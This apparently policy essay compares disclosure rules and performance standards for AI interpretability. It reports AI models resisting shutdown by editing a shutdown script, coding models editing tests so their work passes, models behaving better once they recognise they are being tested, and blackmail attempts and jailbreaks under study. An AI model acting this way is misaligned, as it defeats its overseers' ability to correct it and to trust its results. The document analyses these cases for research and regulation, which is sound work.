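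The EPA dealt with a similar case in the 1990s. Its test for heavy truck engines measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, and averaged the results. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how the engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which increased emissions. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* compares the two scandals. The truck engine manufacturers agreed in 1998 to pay $83 million, then the EPA's largest settlement, and Volkswagen later faced a $14.7 billion judgment. The earlier settlement evidently did not deter Volkswagen, which began cheating about ten years later.

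In both cases the manufacturers knew the test conditions. An AI developer that knew which tasks an analyst would use could train its model on them, and a model that recognises it is being tested might behave differently even if no one planned it. For the coding model, the equivalent of a road test would be to count the tests it alters in real customers' projects. If privacy concerns prevent this, the analyst could suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and repeat the audit.

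### When a performance standard works

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules that dictate a design, because firms can choose how to comply. Coglianese's work suggests that these benefits are likely only when someone can measure the result, the measure tracks the harm, and the regulator can inspect what firms do outside the official test.

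A regulator can measure how often the coding model edits tests and how much an ablation reduces that rate, but it can't yet determine whether an explanation of the behaviour is correct, because competent analysts reach different explanations even for a small model.

A measured result may also improve while the harm stays the same. Suppose a law sets a pass mark for ablation, and a developer trains its model so that a single internal direction controls all edits to test files. Ablating that direction then stops the edits, but if the model has switched to writing code that recognises the test inputs, customers receive as many broken programs as before. The Regulatory Review calls this kind of problem "teaching to the test".

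AI models would be harder to inspect than cars. A regulator can buy a car from a dealer and drive it, but an analyst who wants to see a model's activations usually has to accept the copy the developer provides. The law would have to let the analyst confirm that customers use the same copy, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. Even then, the analyst would be applying a new and untested standard. The EPA took seven years to catch Volkswagen despite having laboratories, engineers and decades of experience.

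Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where regulators can't easily measure results and firms differ too much for one prescribed method. Their argument is a reasonable defence of current frontier AI law. Schuett and colleagues likewise think that high-level principles often suit a regulator that is unsure what conduct would best serve its goal. But they also recommend close oversight, and New Zealand's experience shows the risk of adopting broad goals without it.

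### When disclosure changes what firms do

Disclosure rules depend on a chain of reactions. When a restaurant posts its hygiene grade in the window, diners can compare it with the grade next door and go elsewhere, so the restaurant has a reason to clean its kitchen. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines where this chain breaks in laws that require AI developers to describe their training data. It identifies three fallacies, each of which corresponds to a gap between a law and its purpose.

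A disclosure rule has a *specification gap* when the information it requires can't serve its stated goal. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information. But someone who wants to know whether a model learned from her own data would need to query the dataset, and no current policy gives her that right. Shen and colleagues therefore match each goal with the minimum disclosure it needs and a way to verify it.

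| What the reader wants to know | What the developer must disclose | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use interpretability? | The method and the date | Inspect the logs |
| Does the probe catch test editing? | Known cases, cases caught and false alarms | Run the probe on new cases |
| Does the named mechanism cause it? | Rates before and after ablation, with a random control | Repeat the ablation on the released model |
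| Did the finding affect the release? | The threshold set in advance, and the decision | Compare the dated records |

The state laws ask for little beyond the top row.

The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone verifies. Shen and colleagues show that food labels are a poor model for the "nutrition labels" that advocates often propose for AI. In 1994 US officials sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies responsible later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food companies sometimes police each other, as when the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims. An AI developer could do this to a rival only if it had access to the activations of the rival's model, which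 is unlikely.

When penalties are low, breaking a disclosure rule can also cost less than following it. Violations of AB 2013 carry civil penalties of up to $2,500 each, while an honest description of the training data might invite a costly copyright suit. Penalties under the frontier AI laws are much higher, but a cautious lawyer still has reason to leave out a detection rate, because it could become evidence in a lawsuit after an accident.

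The *impact gap* remains even when the information is accurate. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them without stopping predatory lending. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by warning that every model "may show signs" of every known flaw.

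Few customers will read a report on sparse autoencoders. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain it to everyone else. This approach suits interpretability because a few dozen specialists could read every report that the largest developers publish. Those readers would also need a common format, because they can't compare a developer that counts altered files with one that counts suspicious activations.

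Acting on the information is harder. A business that buys coding tools can switch to one that edits fewer tests, if a competitor offers it. But the victims of an AI catastrophe might never have bought the model, so they couldn't protect themselves by switching, as a diner can by avoiding a restaurant with a poor hygiene grade. Like the neighbours of a chemical plant, they must rely on public pressure, regulators and courts.

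### Where the comparison breaks down

New Zealand's officials knew what counted as a dry wall, and a builder could test for it by spraying a sample wall with water, opening it up and measuring the damp. When the new designs failed, the country could return to methods that builders already understood, such as treated timber and a drained gap behind the cladding. Interpretability has no trusted older method to return to. Researchers also disagree about whether a good explanation must be the only one that fits, or need only predict or control the model's behaviour. A regulator that wrote one of these definitions into law would be taking sides in a scientific dispute. Regulators did not have to do that to define nitrogen oxide limits in grams.

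A bad explanation could also go unnoticed for longer than a bad wall. Rot eventually shows, but if the coding model behaves well for reasons its developer has misunderstood, there may never be a failure that reveals the mistake. The developer may replace the model within a year and could then apply the same mistaken explanation to the next one.

There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than restaurants. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, and researchers still couldn't establish whether grades reduced illness. Comparing perhaps eight developers before and after a law would reveal even less, particularly as their models change every few months. Because the earlier evidence on restaurant grades was weak, Ho and colleagues designed a randomised trial of them in Seattle and the surrounding county. An AI regulator could similarly randomise, but across behaviours instead of firms.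 Each developer would measure ten kinds of misbehaviour and publish the rates for five chosen at random, while the regulator kept the other five confidential. If the published rates fell faster in later models than the confidential ones, disclosure would probably be part of the reason. Eight developers would provide 80 measurements for each generation of models, which is still a small sample but much better than eight.

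## Which research each kind of rule would reward

A legal duty would affect what interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI work on. A disclosure rule favours work that a developer can easily describe and compare with a rival's, regardless of what it shows. A performance standard favours the cheapest work that meets it. Neither rule gives a developer much reason to pay for slow research into how models work, which some researchers consider the most valuable kind.

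### What a developer gains from each project

Suppose the coding developer can deal with test editing in three ways. Locking the test files and retraining the model would take three person-months and cut the rate of test editing from 12% to 0.5%. Finding an internal direction behind the behaviour, and showing on an outside analyst's tasks that disabling it works, would take nine person-months. Reverse-engineering the whole mechanism would take 48 person-months and have a one-in-four chance of success.

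A developer will lock the test files if the law caps test editing at 1%, and will look for the direction if the law requires an explanation that passes an ablation test. Reverse-engineering takes 48 person-months per attempt and has a 25% chance of success, so it would take an average of 192 person-months per success. It makes sense only if no method that takes less work would pass. Once the developer has passed, the law gives it no reason to continue. The developer may even want to hide further progress if it expects the regulator to base next year's required level on this year's best result.

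Under a disclosure rule, the developer could file a truthful paragraph about any of these projects, or about a probe that took an afternoon to build. The developer's reward depends on what readers notice. Most readers can see that 40,000 monitored features is more than a rival's 10,000, but few can judge whether either set detects anything, so the developer has a reason to produce more features.

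Legal liability could also make developers less candid. Suppose that publishing a 60% detection rate would earn the developer goodwill worth $200,000, but has a 1% chance of adding $50 million to a later court judgment. The expected cost is $500,000, so the developer leaves the rate out if the law allows. If the law requires developers to publish every rate they measure, the developer can take fewer measurements. A legislature could bar the use of honestly reported failures in lawsuits, though victims would then lose evidence. Or it could list the measurements developers must make, which would make the disclosure rule partly prescriptive.

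### How a yardstick misdirected research on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has described how this can happen without any law. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and compared designs by how closely they reproduced a model's activations and how few features they needed. The designs improved on both measures. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's December 2025 account of its change of direction, says that nobody knew what a lower error meant if it was still well above zero. The team now thinks it would have progressed much faster by testing autoencoders on practical tasks.

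It ran such a test for a post published in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They expected autoencoder features to work well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

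They compared this approach with an ordinary linear probe, which adds up all the activations with different weights. The probe was nearly perfect, even on 3,850 examples from new datasets with new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

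The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team corrected these, which may have helped the linear probe, since it could otherwise have learned them too. Simpler methods may offer the same advantage, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that they could also detect such patterns. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on the same research, describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough method to compare them with.

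Smith and colleagues therefore gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though they still expected the method to help investigate mysterious failures. Anthropic continued to use autoencoders in its safety work in 2026.

A disclosure law written in 2024 might well have required reconstruction figures, which measure how much of the variation in the data an autoencoder accounts for, because every team already calculated them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows that these figures can be a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the true features. It tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A table of reconstruction figures would have looked informative while encouraging developers to compete on reconstruction instead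 of on finding the true features.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often use an AI model to score how well a written label predicts when a feature activates, then average the scores over all features. Smith and colleagues point out that this gives a feature that activates constantly no more weight than one that hardly ever does. If 990 rare features score 0.9 and ten common ones score 0.2, the average is about 0.89, even if the ten common features account for half of all activations.

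Simple average = (990 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.89

Average weighted by use = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

A developer could truthfully report 0.89, although the labels are poor for half of what the features do.

### Who gains and who loses

The table extends this reasoning to other kinds of research. Its last column assumes a standard that tests explanations by ablation on unseen tasks and requires an outsider to repeat the result.

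| Research | Disclosure rule | Standard for model safety | Standard for explanation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering whole mechanisms | Small gain: impressive to read about, hard to compare | Loses to retraining | Loses, unless the level is too high for partial explanations |
| Sparse autoencoders | Gain: readable labels and plenty of figures | Lose wherever a probe works as well | Some gain, as a way to find candidates for testing |
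| Probes and monitors | Gain, especially if the law requires error rates | Large gain: cheap to run while people use the model | Little gain, because a probe doesn't show what causes a behaviour |
| Auditing with planted flaws | Gain, if developers must also report the flaws they missed | Some gain, as a check on other tests | Large gain, if the standard also tests the developer's tools |
| Replication | None, unless the form asks who repeated the result | Little: the regulator can measure the behaviour again | Large gain |
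| Automated explanation | Large gain: thousands of descriptions at low cost | Little, except to help people decide what to investigate | Gain, if the explanations survive testing |
| Behavioural testing | Little change | Largest gain | Loses |

Automated explanation would probably gain more from a disclosure rule than any other research in the table. An AI model can label every feature in another model overnight, and the rule might reward the number of labels. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) warns that a model's own explanations, such as its chain of thought, don't reliably show what is happening inside it, and calls for deeper checks of the mechanism. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly objects that, with the tool Anthropic used to turn activations into text, nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description.

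Tests with planted flaws may also reward a narrower skill than they seem to. In the 2025 auditing game that three of four teams won, a small fraction of the training data consisted of obviously suspicious documents. DeepMind's team admires the experiment but notes that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. If a law required a high detection rate in games like this, developers would invest in better search, which might not help them find flaws that didn't come from such documents.

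### What researchers already reward

Any law would add to incentives that researchers already have. Orgad and colleagues argue that an interpretability paper can be accepted for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering". Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on making the field more useful, 21.8% were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues call a finding "actionable" if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability itself. They want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and object to "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with each other.

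A disclosure rule that covered only methods would probably strengthen the bias towards novelty, since a new technique reads better in a disclosure than a careful check of an old one. A performance standard would counter that bias by rewarding the applications that reviewers undervalue.

Lan and colleagues are more concerned about the work of checking results. Replications, negative results and small corrections take time but bring researchers little prestige, and many end up in forum threads and private messages. The paper proposes a public platform that would credit people for this work, much as software developers are credited for contributing to shared code. It also argues that standards are still necessary when methods succeed in practice, because someone has to define success. For example, a method may steer a model well on a benchmark that leaves out the cases that matter.

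A biology convention called MIAME would be a good precedent for a disclosure law. It lists the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and reproduce the experiment. It doesn't require any particular result. An equivalent for interpretability could require developers to report the prompts, the ablation method, the results for random parts of the network and the name of anyone outside the company who had repeated the work. The last requirement would give developers a reason to pay for replication, because having no one to name would look bad if a rival did.

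### When any method will do

A standard that lets developers use any method may do nothing for interpretability. DeepMind's team found this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It could edit the shutdown script, and sometimes disabled it even after being asked to allow the shutdown.

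The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not need to examine its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model. But a regulator that had set a limit on Gemini's resistance would have had no reason to ask for more.

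DeepMind's team now generally follows this approach, trying simple methods such as prompts and probes before complicated ones. It also no longer believes that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. If that is right, a law requiring internal evidence for every behaviour would waste effort, and regulators should welcome it when a developer finds an easier way to make its model safe.

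Interpretability has a clearer advantage when observing behaviour isn't enough to answer the question. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Anthropic would have needed people who could work with activations to meet a cap on misbehaviour with test recognition suppressed, like the cap suggested for the coding model.

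Even this standard would not reward a full account of the mechanism. The researchers subtracted a direction, called a *steering vector*, from the model's activations, and the best one came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for research that solves specific problems without completely understanding a model.

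The developer also shouldn't choose the vector. Several vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was being tested without making it more likely to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours under study. Anthropic's researchers kept looking because they wanted to understand what was happening. A developer facing a legal cap could stop at one of those vectors and truthfully report that suppression made no difference. An outside analyst would have to choose the vectors and check that they changed the model's belief about being tested.

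### The case for slower, more ambitious work

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind's change of direction within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he gives his personal case for trying to fully understand neural networks. He compares behavioural experiments to adding print statements to a faulty program, each of which gives only a few clues. Full understanding would be like a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Full understanding matters most when outward behaviour can't show which of two hypotheses is right, for example whether or not a model is scheming. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

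He points to recent progress. In 2022, researchers explained the exercise about Mary and John with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 in all. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easier to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

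A strict legal standard could discourage such work. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. If a law required developers to pass one of those tests, they would all fail, and those that had made real progress would get no credit for it. A weak test would give developers no reason to improve. Researchers already have a similar problem, because a result from a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one.

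A disclosure rule could help here by having developers report the hardest test that an explanation had passed. At one level, the test might replace everything outside the circuit with its average value on the task being studied. Gao's team uses a stricter version that averages over all the model's training text. Full causal scrubbing is stricter still. A developer could then gain credit by moving up a level, long before anyone could meet a demanding standard.

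DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but thinks researchers should also show its value on practical tasks. The team's members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. The team expects its own work to be useful within about ten years, and aims to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory project is promising. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small steps.

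There is some evidence that basic findings can have unexpected benefits. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford gives several examples, including the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. That discovery led to better designs for another type of language model. Neither kind of rule would have rewarded the research in advance, and a safety standard wouldn't have rewarded it afterwards, because the benefit was a more capable model.

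Gao explains persuasively why understanding would be valuable, but doesn't show that a legal standard is a good way to get it. A developer that has to pass a test every year will rarely choose a project that might take ten years. Public funding seems better suited to such long projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends grants, prizes, tax credits and a preference for interpretable systems in government purchasing. When comparing bids, for example, an agency might add 15% to the price of a system that nobody can explain. An opaque system offered at $10 million would then count as $11.5 million and lose to an interpretable one at $11 million. But the agency would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which is currently difficult, according to the memo.

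### Disclosure first, then a standard

The same difficulty is a reason to start with disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists thinks requiring companies to report how they use interpretability could help, but might not give enough information to rank their efforts. It calls standard measures "potentially premature" but suggests the National Institute of Standards and Technology could begin developing them.

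A legislature could plan for both stages from the start. For two years, developers would report the same few measurements for the same behaviours, including any failures. The regulator would pay outsiders to repeat a sample, and would check which measurements predicted something useful, such as how often the next version of the model misbehaved. Only measurements that passed both checks could become standards. For example, the regulator would drop detection rates for planted flaws if they didn't predict the problems that customers later found, even if they made companies easy to compare.

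The first stage might never end. Developers that wanted to avoid a standard could keep arguing that the science was immature and cite their own vague reports as evidence. Amodei's 2027 target could slip without any legal consequence. The law could help by requiring the regulator either to adopt at least one standard by the end of 2029 or to publish its reasons for not doing so and the evidence that would change its mind. A regulator could still miss the deadline or give weak reasons, but it would have to defend the delay in public.

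A deadline also increases the risk of adopting a poor measure. If a regulator had required in 2024 that autoencoders account for 70% of the variation in a model's activations, developers might have spent years meeting that target. DeepMind's researchers could abandon their measure as soon as they lost confidence in it, but a company with a legal duty would have had to keep reporting it. The regulator should therefore test any proposed measure on models with known flaws, and the standard should expire after perhaps three years unless someone shows that the measure still predicts how models behave.

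Even a good measure can become worse once developers have a reason to optimise for it. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss real strategic deception. The regulator would need to keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly, with help from people trying to defeat the detector.

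Developers would also know during the reporting stage that their figures might determine the later standard. A company with an unusually good probe might report a mediocre result to keep the future requirement low, while a weaker company might exaggerate. Repeating a sample of the measurements would catch some exaggeration, but a developer could still understate its abilities by reporting an older probe. The regulator could reduce the temptation by promising that, for a fixed period, a company's own results would not raise the level it had to meet, or by basing the level on independent trials instead of the companies' reports.
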